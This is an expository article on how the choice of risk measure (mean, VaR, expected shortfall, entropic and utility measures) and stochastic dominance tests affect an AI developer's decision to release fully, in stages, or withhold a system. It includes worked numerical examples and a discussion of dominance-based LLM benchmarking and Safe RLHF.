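# Robustness of optimal deployment decisions to the choice of risk measure

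## The release choice, risk measures and what the test asks

A risk measure summarizes an option's distribution of losses as a single number, which a decision maker can use to rank the options. The simplest measure averages all possible losses, while others depend only on the bad cases, so two reasonable measures can rank the same options differently. A decision is robust to the choice of risk measure if replacing one reasonable measure with another does not change the decision.

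Most of the theory comes from finance and insurance, where supervisors use risk measures to set the capital that a firm must hold against losses. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and a large mathematical literature followed. Water planners and others planning under deep uncertainty separately faced the problem of choosing a measure. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) set out conditions under which different ways of scoring plans agree or disagree, and tested them on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. An organisation deciding whether to release a new technology is in a similar position, because it must weigh a likely, moderate benefit against an unlikely, very large harm.

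### One release, three options

Suppose a developer has finished an AI system. Full release makes the system available to everyone. Staged release gives it to a limited group of users first, which earns less but limits the damage a fault can do. The developer can also withhold the system, which has a payoff of zero. The payoffs below are invented. Each is the net value of an outcome, so larger numbers are better, and a loss is a payoff with its sign reversed.

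| Option | Good outcome | Mediocre outcome | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 (93%) | 30 (6%) | −1000 (1%) |
| Staged release | 60 (93%) | 20 (6.5%) | −300 (0.5%) |
| Withholding | 0 (100%) | none | none |

The mean weights each payoff by its probability. For full release it is 0.93 × 100 + 0.06 × 30 − 0.01 × 1000 = 84.8, for staged release it is 55.6, and for withholding it is 0.

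Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a single point of the distribution, the loss that the outcome exceeds with at most a stated small probability. For a loss $L$ and a level $p$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L)=\inf\{x:\ P(L\le x)\ge p\}.$$

At 95%, the relevant payoff is the one at which the running total of probability, counted upwards from the worst outcome, first passes 5%. For full release, the disaster has a probability of 1% and the mediocre outcome brings the total to 7%, so this payoff is 30. For staged release, it is 20.

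Expected shortfall (ES), also known as CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share of cases:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L)=\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_s(L)\,ds.$$

The worst 5% of cases under full release are the 1% that end in disaster and another 4% with mediocre outcomes. Their average payoff is (0.01 × −1000 + 0.04 × 30) / 0.05 = −176. For staged release, the average over the worst 5% is (0.005 × −300 + 0.045 × 20) / 0.05 = −12.

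| Option | Mean payoff | Payoff at the 95% VaR | Average payoff in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 84.8 | 30 | −176 |
| Staged release | 55.6 | 20 | −12 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release ranks first under the mean and VaR but last under ES, where withholding ranks first. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in all three cases.

VaR and ES differ so much here because VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold. If the disaster payoff were −1,000,000 instead of −1000, the VaR of full release would still be a payoff of 30. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, list this among VaR's serious deficiencies, but note that it was still the industry standard at the time.

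They also give a second way of reading ES, which helps in judging whether 95% is a sensible level. ES equals the worst expected loss under any reweighting that multiplies no case's probability by more than 1/(1 − p). At 95% the limit is a factor of 20. The worst reweighting of full release makes the disaster 20% likely and the mediocre outcome 80% likely, which again gives 0.2 × −1000 + 0.8 × 30 = −176. Someone who ranks releases by ES at 95% therefore acts like someone who cares only about averages and believes the disaster is twenty times as likely as the table shows. Whether that is prudent or excessive depends a good deal on how much one trusts the 1% probability.

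### Measures with an adjustable attitude to risk

A spectral measure is a weighted average of ES at different levels,

$$\rho_\mu(L)=\int_{[0,1]} \mathrm{ES}_p(L)\,\mu(dp),$$

where the weights $\mu$ add up to one and ES at level 0 is simply the mean. Put half the weight on the mean and half on ES at 95%. Full release then scores (84.8 − 176) / 2 = −45.6, staged release scores 21.8, and withholding scores 0. Staged release wins, although it came second under all three of the earlier measures.

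The entropic measure gives large losses exponentially more weight, at a rate that a parameter $\gamma>0$ controls:

$$e_\gamma(L)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log E\!\left[e^{\gamma L}\right].$$

With its sign reversed, this number is a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that a decision maker values exactly as much as the gamble. As $\gamma$ falls to zero it approaches the mean, and as $\gamma$ grows without limit it approaches the worst outcome. The certainty equivalents for the example are these:

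| $\gamma$ | Full release | Staged release | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75.9 | 55.2 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.003 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 0 | Staged release |
| 0.005 | −148.4 | 52.2 | 0 | Staged release |
| 0.02 | −769.7 | −42.5 | 0 | Withholding |

So one formula can put any of the three options first.

Economists more often begin with a valuation function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome before anyone averages the values. The standard choice is utility with constant relative risk aversion. If $w$ is total wealth after the outcome, then

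$$u(w)=\frac{w^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\quad(\eta\neq 1),\qquad u(w)=\ln w\quad(\eta=1),$$

and the best option is the one with the highest expected $u(w)$. A larger $\eta$ means more aversion to risk. The formula needs a starting wealth, since it has no meaning once $w$ falls to zero or below for $\eta\ge 1$. Take $\eta=3$. A developer that starts with 2000 has certainty equivalents of 60.9 for full release and 54.9 for staged release, and releases fully. Another that starts with 1200 has certainty equivalents of −108.9 and 54.3, and releases in stages. Their attitudes are identical, but the disaster would leave the poorer developer with 200.

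Maximising utility can also be equivalent to minimising a risk measure, and *Decision-making under risk* (Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi, 2023) gives six axioms under which it is. A person who satisfies these axioms evaluates each option by its lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions they consider possible, which is the same construction as the reweighting behind ES. The ordinary utility function above does not have this form, so the comparison has to include it separately.

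### Which measures belong in the comparison

A test over every conceivable formula would mean little, because some formulas rank options in ways that nobody would defend. People usually narrow the set by listing properties that a risk measure should have. Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, restate these properties as claims about which of two options a person finds riskier, which makes them easier to argue about.

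Monotonicity is the least controversial requirement. If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it must not count as riskier. The variance fails this requirement because good surprises raise it just as bad ones do, and adding the mean does not fix the problem. The mean-variance rule minimises the expected loss plus $\kappa$ times the variance. With $\kappa=0.01$, staged release scores −55.6 + 7.3 = −48.3, which is better than withholding's score of 0. Now suppose the developer finds that in one case in a hundred the good outcome would be worth 1060 instead of 60. No outcome has become worse, but the variance rises from about 733 to about 10,721. The score becomes −65.6 + 107.2 = 41.6, and the rule now favours withholding.

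Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, study a family of measures in which the source of this fault is easy to see. Each member has the form

$$\rho_\ell(L)=\inf_m\{\,m+E[\ell(L-m)]\,\}.$$

The decision maker sets aside an amount $m$ in advance and then incurs a penalty $\ell(x)$, where $x$ is the loss minus $m$. With $\ell(x)=\max(x,0)/(1-p)$, the result is ES and the best $m$ is the VaR. (For full release, $m=-30$ and the total is −30 + 0.01 × 1030 / 0.05 = 176, as before.) An exponential penalty gives the entropic measure. The mean-variance rule comes from $\ell(x)=x+\kappa x^2$, which rises again for large gains. At $\kappa=0.01$, once a payoff is more than 50 above the mean, raising it further worsens the score.

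Convexity requires that a mixture of two positions score no worse than the average of their scores, so that spreading a risk never counts as increasing it. VaR violates this requirement, as Föllmer and Weber argue. Suppose two systems each have an independent 4% chance of losing 1000 and otherwise lose nothing. At the 95% level, each has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 1000. This objection has limited force for a developer making a single release, who cannot hold half of one option and half of another. It matters more to a firm that releases many systems and approves each separately.

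Cash invariance means that adding a sure amount $c$ to an option lowers its measured risk by exactly $c$, so adding the same sure gain or loss to every option does not change their ranking. Bankers find this natural, because a position that certainly pays $c$ more needs $c$ less in reserve. Delage and Li call it the property most open to controversy, and they expect it to suit only people whose aversion to a given absolute risk stays about the same as they become richer or poorer. The two developers with 2000 and 1200 do not fit this description. The property also excludes almost all utility functions. By a result dating to Bruno de Finetti in 1931, the entropic measures, with the mean as their limit, are the only risk measures that are both cash-invariant and certainty equivalents of a utility function.

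A law-invariant measure depends only on the probabilities of the losses, whichever events cause them. Everything computed from the table so far has relied on this property, since the table does not identify the disaster. Delage and Li show the limitation with two investments that have the same odds. One loses money exactly when the economy is in recession, and the other loses it on what is effectively a coin toss. A law-invariant measure scores them equally, though many people would not. A developer who thinks a failure would do more harm during a wider crisis can still use such measures, but must include the extra harm in the payoffs.

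| Measure | Monotone | Convex | Cash-invariant | Law-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ES and spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic measure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-variance | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected utility, constant relative risk aversion | yes | yes | no | yes |

Artzner and colleagues also required that doubling every loss should double the measured risk. A measure with this property as well as monotonicity, cash invariance and convexity is coherent. ES and the spectral measures are coherent, but the entropic measure is not. Föllmer and Weber doubt that this counts against the entropic measure, because under a coherent measure an acceptable position stays acceptable however many times larger it becomes.

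The test can omit the variance and the mean-variance rule. VaR is a borderline case. It is not convex and does not measure how large a disaster would be, which are good reasons to distrust it, but it stays in because firms use it and a developer may want to know whether a decision depends on it. Expected utility also stays in, because cash invariance is a convention of capital regulation that a person can reasonably reject. The law-invariant measures that are also monotone, cash-invariant and convex all respect second-order stochastic dominance, which sometimes settles a ranking without any choice among them.

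### What counts as the same decision

"The decision does not change" can mean several things, and a test can pass in one sense and fail in another.

For someone who has to act once, the natural question is whether the best option stays the same when the risk measure changes. In the example it changes, since the mean favours full release and ES favours withholding. It stays the same over a narrower range, where the entropic measure ranks staged release first at both $\gamma=0.003$ and $\gamma=0.005$.

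Requiring the whole ranking to stay the same is a stricter standard than requiring the same winner. Between those same two values of $\gamma$, full release drops from second place to last while the winner stays the same. This matters if the winner may become unavailable, say because a partner needed for the staged release withdraws, and the developer falls back on the runner-up. The software documentation for the *rapid.robustness.analysis package* uses Kendall's tau-b to measure how similar the results of two metrics are. When there are no ties, tau-b is the number of pairs that both metrics put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, tau is 1 for the mean and VaR, which agree on all three pairs of options, and −1 for the mean and ES at 95%, which disagree on all three.

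One can also ask how much it costs to choose by the wrong measure. If $\rho$ is the measure that the decision maker would endorse on reflection, and some other measure led to option $a$, the cost is

$$\rho(a)-\min_b \rho(b).$$

Choosing by the mean when ES is the right measure lowers the average payoff in the worst 5% of cases by 176, the difference between full release and withholding. Choosing by ES when the mean is right lowers the mean payoff by 84.8. Both losses are large here. If two options were nearly tied, the best option could change between measures with a loss too small to matter, and a test that recorded only the best option would raise a false alarm. The loss is zero whenever the best option stays the same, so a standard that limits this loss is the easiest of the three to pass. It is probably also the most informative, though it requires a judgement about how small the loss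 must be.

### Errors in the probabilities and in the estimates

All of this assumes that the probabilities in the table are correct. Two other problems are also called robustness, and a decision can be safe from one of the three but badly exposed to another.

An optimised choice may be fragile because it relies on the wrong distribution. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, hold the measure fixed and compare three quantities: the risk the decision maker believes the chosen option has, the risk it actually has, and the lowest risk attainable had the true distribution been known. Suppose the developer ranks by the mean and releases fully, but the real chance of disaster under full release is 10% rather than the assumed 1%, with the difference taken from the chance of the good outcome. The developer expected a mean of 84.8, but the true mean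 is −14.2, a shortfall of 99. Staged release would still have averaged 55.6, so 69.8 of the shortfall was avoidable and the other 29.2 was not. For capital regulation, Embrechts, Schied and Wang care about the whole shortfall, because the firm has already set its reserves by the figure it believed.

Their main result is that, in the three investment problems they study, the choice that minimises VaR is never robust under their general conditions, whereas choices that minimise ES generally are, provided an optimum exists. An investor who minimises VaR at 95% has an incentive to push losses into the worst 5% of cases, where they do not affect VaR. A small error in the model is then enough to bring those losses back across the threshold. The release example has the same weakness. With a 4.9% chance of disaster, the VaR of full release is a payoff of 30, but at 5.1% it is a loss of 1000. ES moves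 only from a loss of about 979 to a loss of 1000.

A developer who estimates a risk measure from a sample of test results or simulations also wants the estimate to change little when the sample changes a little. Suppose a sample has 1,000 records in the proportions of the table for full release. If one good outcome becomes a disaster, the VaR does not change, the mean falls by 1.1, and the average payoff in the worst 5% falls by 20.6. VaR is robust in the classical statistical sense and ES is not, but Föllmer and Weber point out that convex measures are meant to be sensitive to the tail. They describe a graded index of robustness, due to Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle, on which convex measures range from 0 to 1. The entropic measure scores 0, ES scores 1, and VaR lies above the top of that range.

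Of these measures, VaR is the most stable to estimate but the most fragile to optimise. These properties don't determine whether the developer would make the same decision if it replaced VaR with another measure. Even a developer who knew every probability exactly could find that the mean and ES favour opposite options.

### What to fix before the test

The test starts with the list of options, because that list can determine the result. If staged release is removed from the example, full release is the best choice at $\gamma=0.003$ and withholding is the best at $\gamma=0.005$, so the decision is no longer robust, as it was with all three options. Someone who wants a test to pass or fail can often get that result by leaving options out.

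The test also needs a stated outcome scale, including whose gains and losses count, in what unit, and from what starting point. ES gives the same ranking in dollars or millions of dollars, but the entropic measure does so only if $\gamma$ changes with the unit. If every gain and loss is five times as large, the ranking at $\gamma=0.001$ matches the original ranking at $\gamma=0.005$, and the best option changes from full to staged release. With constant relative risk aversion, the starting wealth must also be stated.

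The distribution has to stay the same while the risk measure varies. Otherwise, nobody could tell which of the two caused a change in the best option. This is hard to do honestly when the worst losses are rare, because the measures that differ most from the mean depend most on those losses. A developer can still repeat the whole test under a second distribution, as long as they keep the two sets of results separate.

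The last item is the family of measures, with a range for each parameter. Delage and Li treat the decision maker's true measure as unknown and look for the option that does best under the most pessimistic candidate. If every convex measure is a candidate, the most pessimistic is the largest possible loss, which they expect most people to find too conservative. In the example, that measure gives losses of 1000, 300 and 0. If the family includes both this measure and the mean, almost any release that carries some chance of harm will fail the test. Delage and Li narrow the family by asking the decision maker to compare pairs of gambles and keeping only the measures that fit the answers. A single answer can rule out many measures. For example, a developer who prefers full release to withholding rules out ES at 95% and the entropic measure at $\gamma=0.005$ and above.

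## Checking whether one option beats another under every measure

A developer cannot compute every risk measure, because even a narrow family has infinitely many members. But for some pairs of options, one option's distribution is better in a way that a very wide class of measures reflects. Such relations are called stochastic dominance. Checking for dominance is a good first test because it requires no choice of measure or parameter, and the developer can drop any option that another one dominates.

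### First-order and second-order dominance

Let $q_X(t)$ be the quantile of a payoff $X$, the payoff at which the running total of probability, counted upwards from the worst outcome, reaches $t$. It is VaR at level $1-t$ with the sign reversed. Option $X$ first-order dominates option $Y$ if

$$q_X(t)\ge q_Y(t)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If $X$ first-order dominates another option, every quantile of its payoff is at least as high, including the median and the worst 1% mark. Anyone who prefers more to less ranks $X$ at least as high, whether they avoid risk or seek it. *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity* (Bernard, Junike and colleagues, 2023) describes first-order dominance as the common agreement of all investors with increasing, law-invariant preferences, a larger group than those who maximise expected utility.

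A single crossing of the quantiles is enough to defeat first-order dominance. Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. It adds up the quantiles from the bottom,

$$G_X(t)=\int_0^t q_X(s)\,ds,$$

and requires $G_X(t)\ge G_Y(t)$ for every $t$. A better result in the bad cases can now make up for a worse one in the good cases, but never the other way round. At $t=1$ the integral is the mean, so the dominating option cannot have the lower mean. It cannot have the lower worst outcome either.

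Dividing $G_X(t)$ by $t$ gives the average payoff in the worst share $t$ of cases. Second-order dominance therefore means that, at every level, $X$'s expected shortfall is no higher than $Y$'s.

### Why so many measures agree

For payoffs $X$ and $Y$, the following statements are equivalent under conditions given below:

- At every level, $X$ has an ES no higher than that of $Y$.
- For every target $r$, the average shortfall below the target, $E[\max(r-X,0)]$, is no larger for $X$ than for $Y$.
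- Every increasing concave utility function gives $X$ at least as high an expected utility.
- Every law-invariant convex risk measure assigns $X$ no more risk.

The proof has three steps. The first connects ES with targets, through a formula that Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska (2004), in *On Mean-Risk Models Consistent with Stochastic Dominance*, take from earlier work by Ogryczak and Ruszczyński:

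$$G_X(t)=\max_r\{\,tr-E[\max(r-X,0)]\,\}.$$

If $X$ has the smaller average shortfall at every target, then every expression in the braces is at least as large for $X$, and so is the maximum. Convex duality gives the reverse formula, $E[\max(r-X,0)]=\max_t\{tr-G_X(t)\}$, and the same argument then proves the converse.

The second step uses the utility function $-\max(r-x,0)$, which rises with slope one up to $r$ and is flat afterwards, so it is increasing and concave. If $X$ has at least as high an expected utility as the other option under every increasing concave utility, its average shortfall is no larger at any target $r$. Conversely, one can approximate any increasing concave function on a bounded range by a constant plus a positively weighted sum of these simple functions, with one kink wherever the slope drops. If $X$'s average shortfall is no larger at any target, $X$ does at least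 as well on every term and therefore on the sum.

The third step uses the fact that one can write every law-invariant convex risk measure as

$$\rho(L)=\sup_\mu\left\{\int \mathrm{ES}_p(L)\,\mu(dp)-\beta(\mu)\right\},$$

the largest of many weighted averages of ES, each reduced by a penalty $\beta(\mu)$ that is the same for all options. If $X$ has a lower ES at every level, every term falls and the maximum cannot rise. The converse is immediate, since each ES is itself a law-invariant convex risk measure.

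*A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) states the ES and utility versions for payoffs with a finite mean on an atomless probability space, meaning one on which a continuously distributed random number can be defined. Discrete payoffs such as those in the release example are still allowed, because one can always add an independent random number to the model. The version for risk measures usually also assumes that payoffs are bounded. *Risk sharing under heterogeneous beliefs without convexity* (2021) states it for measures that are monotone, cash-invariant, convex and law-invariant, and that assign zero risk to a sure payoff of zero.

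A risk measure can respect second-order dominance without being convex. *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) shows that a monotone, cash-invariant measure on bounded payoffs respects second-order dominance exactly when it is law-invariant, satisfies a weaker convexity condition for identically distributed positions, and has the Fatou property. The Fatou property is a continuity condition under which the risk of a limit cannot exceed the limit of the risks. For example, suppose a firm scores each option by two law-invariant convex measures and always uses the more lenient score. This combined rule may not be convex, but it still respects dominance. *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles* (Mao and Wang, 2020) studies this wider class and gives four equivalent descriptions of its risk aversion, one of which is a preference for diversification.

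*Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021) points out that VaR lies outside the class. Variance does too. A developer who wants to penalise spread can take the mean payoff and subtract a multiple of the average amount by which payoffs fall below it. According to Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska, this rule respects second-order dominance if the multiplier is at most one.

Tail conditional expectation, which averages all losses at or beyond the VaR, also fails, although it equals ES for continuous losses. With discrete outcomes it can violate even first-order dominance, and *Consistent measures of risk*, a discussion paper of the Financial Markets Group, makes it the exception among downside measures for this reason. In the release example, the 95% VaR under full release falls among the mediocre outcomes, so tail conditional expectation averages the worst 7% of cases, a payoff of −117. If a quarter of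 the mediocre outcomes improve from 30 to 31, they drop out of the average, which then covers only the worst 5.5%, and the score worsens to −157. ES stays at −176. A dominance test on a table of outcomes should therefore split the probability at the threshold, as the ES formula does.

### The three options

Payoffs in the example take only a few values, so each $G$ consists of straight segments. It is therefore enough to compare the options at the endpoints of these segments.

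| Worst share of cases | Full release | Staged release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −5.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1% | −10.0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 7% | −8.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 100% | 84.8 | 55.6 | 0 |

No option has second-order dominance over another, because withholding is best and full release worst in the first three rows, while the last row reverses that order. This also rules out first-order dominance, which would imply second-order dominance.

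Suppose a disaster under full release would cost 5000 instead of 1000. The full-release column becomes −25, −50, −48.2 and 44.8, which is below staged release in every row. Staged release now second-order dominates full release, as it would for any disaster costing 3920 or more. The developer can therefore drop full release without deciding how risk-averse to be. The dominance is not first-order, because full release still earns more when things go well. VaR at 95% still ranks full release above staged release, although no measure in the theorem does.

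This doesn't settle the choice between staged release and withholding. Staged release can't dominate while it has any chance of a loss, however unlikely a disaster is, because withholding is certain to yield zero and so has a better worst outcome. Withholding dominates any release whose mean is zero or less. This asymmetry, which a cautious developer might take as support for withholding, depends on the assumption that withholding carries no risk. If a competitor might release a more dangerous system in the meantime, withholding has bad outcomes of its own and a release could dominate it.

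Dominance is more common between versions of the same release. Suppose that, in the original example, monitoring lowers the payoff by 2 in every good or mediocre outcome of a full release and cuts the loss in a disaster from 1000 to 500. The values of $G$ at 1%, 7% and 100% rise from −10, −8.2 and 84.8 to −5, −3.3 and 87.8, so full release with monitoring dominates full release without it. Guan and colleagues give a condition that identifies such improvements directly. An addition improves an option for every risk-averse person if the addition's expected value is non-negative across the worst $x$% of outcomes of the combined position, for every $x$. Monitoring meets this condition because it gains 500 in the disaster and its average benefit stays positive as $x$ rises to 100.

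Bernard and colleagues study investors who are unsure of the probabilities and require a payoff to dominate a target distribution under every probability measure they find plausible. The developer can likewise check whether staged release dominates full release under every plausible disaster probability. If the disaster stays at −5000, staged release is unchanged, and the probability of the good outcome under full release offsets any change in the probability of disaster, then staged release dominates whenever the disaster probability under full release is about 0.79% or more. A developer who thinks the true figure could be 0.5% cannot yet rule out full release.

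### Ignoring small violations

Exact dominance can fail for reasons that hardly anyone cares about. A gamble that pays a million 99 times in 100 and otherwise nothing does not dominate a sure payment of 1, because its worst outcome is lower. Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed almost stochastic dominance in 2002 to deal with such cases. Write $F_X(x)$ for the probability that $X$ is at most $x$. Their first-order version requires

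$$\int (F_X(x)-F_Y(x))_+\,dx\ \le\ \varepsilon\int |F_X(x)-F_Y(x)|\,dx,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ keeps only positive values and $\varepsilon$ is less than one half. The left side is the area between the two curves that counts against $X$, and the integral on the right is the whole area between them. For the gamble, the area against is about one part in 100 million.

A short calculation shows whose preferences this ignores. The difference in expected utility is

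$$E[u(X)]-E[u(Y)]=\int u'(x)\,(F_Y(x)-F_X(x))\,dx,$$

where $u'(x)$, the marginal utility, is the value of one more unit of payoff at $x$. Let $A$ be the area in favour of $X$ and $B$ the area against. The least favourable utility function has a high marginal utility throughout $B$ and a low one throughout $A$. Even then $X$ wins, provided the highest marginal utility is at most $A/B$ times the lowest. At the threshold this limit equals $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. *When risk defies order* (2025) notes that relaxations of this kind leave out agents whose risk aversion counts as extreme, and let in some who are locally risk-loving.

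In the original example, when full release is compared with staged release, the area against full release is 8.6 and the area in its favour is 37.8. Full release therefore almost dominates staged release at $\varepsilon=0.185$ or above. At that threshold, the test excludes some people for whom a unit of payoff in a disaster is worth more than 4.4 times a unit in the good outcome. The entropic measure with $\gamma=0.001$ is within the limit, since its marginal utility varies by a factor of about 3 between payoffs of −1000 and 100. With $\gamma=0.003$, the factor is 27, so that measure, which ranks staged release first, is excluded.

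The relaxation therefore removes the disagreement by excluding the people who give the disaster the most weight. It also gives no extra weight to concentrated losses. In the comparison of full release with withholding, a 1% chance of losing 1000 contributes an area of 10, and so does a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million. If the dispute over a release is about how much a rare catastrophe should matter, using a test that treats these two risks alike assumes an answer to that dispute.

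The exact formula also matters more than one might expect. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use versions that square the gaps between quantiles, or between integrated quantiles, before adding them up. Each version gives a violation ratio between 0, for exact dominance, and 1, for exact dominance in the opposite direction. For full release over staged release the ratios are these:

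| What the ratio compares | Violation ratio | Almost dominant at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas, as in Leshno and Levy | 0.185 | Full release |
| Squared gaps between quantiles | 0.837 | Staged release |
| Squared gaps between integrated quantiles | 0.040 | Full release |

Squaring the quantile gaps gives great weight to the differences of 700 and 1020 in the worst 1% of cases. Integrating before squaring spreads these differences out, so the gap they produce never exceeds 8.6, while the gap in favour of full release grows to 29.2. The second-order version is the most favourable of the three to the riskier option, even though it is supposed to reflect risk aversion.

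The same concern arises with the simulated scores that Nitsure and colleagues use to test their method. They compare a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2, and calculate that the wider distribution almost dominates in the second order at $\varepsilon=0.45$. A normal distribution can exactly dominate another in the second order only if its variance is no larger, so the wider distribution does not exactly dominate here. A score below −3 is about thirty times as likely under the wider distribution.

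Almost dominance is reasonable when the worst possible outcome is modest and people broadly agree on how bad it is. For a release that could end in catastrophe, it would be better to report the limit on marginal utility than to fix $\varepsilon$ in advance. The people responsible can then say whether they would value a unit in a disaster at more than 4.4 times a unit in the good outcome.

### Dominance tests on language models

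Comparing language models by their scores is closer to the modest case, and Nitsure and colleagues made an early attempt at it. They used eight automatic metrics to score the outputs of 12 models on 5,000 test instructions with expected answers. They replaced each score with its percentile among all models' scores on that metric, then took the geometric mean of the eight percentiles. They averaged each model's violation ratios against the other eleven and, after significance tests on every pair, ranked the models by this average.

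Public leaderboards often use the mean win rate, which counts how often a model scores better than others and ignores how badly it does when it loses. Flan-T5, one of the 12 models, shows the difference:

| Ranking method | Flan-T5's rank, combined score | Flan-T5's rank, metric by metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 6 | 5 |
| First-order relative dominance | 11 | 8 |
| Second-order relative dominance | 12 | 12 |

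Nitsure and colleagues attribute the gap to Flan-T5's frequent very low scores. ChatGPT also ranked Flan-T5 near the bottom when judging the same outputs, so the low rank does not come only from the choice of metrics. On the combined score, the second-order ranking exactly matched the ranking from aggregating several mean-risk measures.

The study ranks models by average violation ratios, so the top model may not exactly dominate any other. Its statistical theory also assumes that scores lie within fixed bounds and have a smooth density. The combined scores are bounded because percentiles lie between 0 and 1, but a model's worst answer could become a thousand times more harmful without changing its percentile. That may be acceptable for ranking models on how well they follow instructions. A release decision that depends on the size of a disaster must use the losses themselves, which may have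 no known bound.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends almost first-order dominance to several metrics without combining them into one number. More recent work uses dominance in training rather than evaluation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, and a variant called Safe RLHF also limits the average harm score that a second model assigns to those answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this limit with a penalty that pushes the whole distribution of harm scores below that of a reference model. The quantiles can be weighted so that the penalty targets a chosen spectral measure, such as ES. Improvement by the full target amount is guaranteed only if no quantile with positive weight is worse than the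 reference model's.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model under seven weightings. The cost model used in training classified 97% of answers from the version weighted towards ES as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. This version had lower tail costs than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so neither dominated the other. Two of the seven versions, including the one weighted towards VaR, had slightly worse average results than Safe RLHF even on the measure they were trained to improve, though the differences were well within the variation between training runs.

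### Sampling error

A developer usually has test records instead of known probabilities. The resulting sampling error affects a dominance check more than a comparison of means, because dominance must hold at every quantile, including the extreme ones, where there are the fewest observations. At the lowest quantile, the check compares only the worst record of each option.

Sampling error can make one option appear to dominate another when it does not, or hide dominance that exists. Suppose the developer has 200 independent records of a staged release whose true chance of disaster is 0.5%. With probability 37%, the sample contains no disaster, so every payoff in it is positive and staged release appears to first-order dominate withholding, although it cannot under the true probabilities. The same happens to full release with probability 13%. Now suppose one option truly dominates another because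 it is better in the middle of the distribution, while both have the same continuous distribution of very bad outcomes. In samples of equal size, the worst record is equally likely to come from either option, so an exact test fails to detect the dominance at least half the time.

Nitsure and colleagues say they use almost dominance because of this difficulty. Their test assumes that $X$ does not almost dominate $Y$, and rejects this assumption only if the violation ratio in the sample is below $\varepsilon$ by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. They estimate the margin with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing records and measures how much the ratio varies. The bootstrap handles ordinary noise well, but it cannot produce a disaster that is missing from the records. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, a developer needs about 600 records if its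 probability is 0.5%, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. With fewer records, the comparison of the worst outcomes depends on how the developer extrapolates beyond the sample.

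## When the shape of the losses makes all measures agree

Dominance compares options two at a time, but many decisions involve a continuous choice, such as how to divide a budget or how much insurance to buy. In a few such problems, every risk measure in a broad class leads to exactly the same choice. This agreement depends on an assumption about the losses or the terms on offer, and a small change in that assumption can end it.

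### Portfolios that differ only in scale

Suppose a firm puts a share $w_i$ of its budget into each investment $i$, and the investments have payoffs $X=(X_1,\dots,X_d)$. The payoffs are elliptical if $X=\mu+AY$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector, $A$ is a fixed matrix, and $Y$ is a random vector whose distribution stays the same under any rotation. The multivariate normal distribution and the heavier-tailed multivariate Student t distribution are both elliptical.

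Rotation makes the problem much simpler. Any weighted sum $a^\top Y$ has the same distribution as $\|a\|\,Y_1$, because one can rotate the axes until $a$ points along the first of them. The payoff of the whole portfolio therefore has the same distribution as

$$w^\top\mu+\|A^\top w\|\,Y_1.$$

Every portfolio has the same shape, and only its centre and scale depend on the weights. Now take a risk measure that is law-invariant, cash-invariant and positively homogeneous, so that scaling every loss scales the risk by the same factor. Since $Y_1$ is symmetric, the risk of the portfolio is

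$$\rho(-w^\top X)=-w^\top\mu+\|A^\top w\|\,\rho(Y_1).$$

If the firm fixes the mean payoff $w^\top\mu$, it can lower the risk only by lowering $\|A^\top w\|$, provided $\rho(Y_1)$ is positive. The variance is proportional to $\|A^\top w\|^2$, so every such measure selects the minimum-variance portfolio. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2002) made this result well known among risk managers.

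The proof does not use convexity, so it covers VaR at any level above 50%. For the mean, $\rho(Y_1)=0$, so portfolios with the same mean are tied. The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, but whenever it is finite it gives the same optimal portfolio, because at a fixed mean the portfolio with the smallest scale second-order dominates the others.

If the options have different means, the measures can disagree even when payoffs are elliptical. Suppose each release in the example had a normal payoff with the mean and standard deviation given in the table, where the standard deviation is 110.3 for full release and 27.1 for staged release. Every measure covered by the theorem then scores an option as its mean minus $k$ standard deviations, where only $k$ depends on the measure. Full release is best if $k$ is below 0.35, staged release is best between 0.35 and 2.05, and withholding is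 best above 2.05. The mean has $k=0$, VaR at 95% has $k=1.64$ and ES at 95% has $k=2.06$, so they choose three different options.

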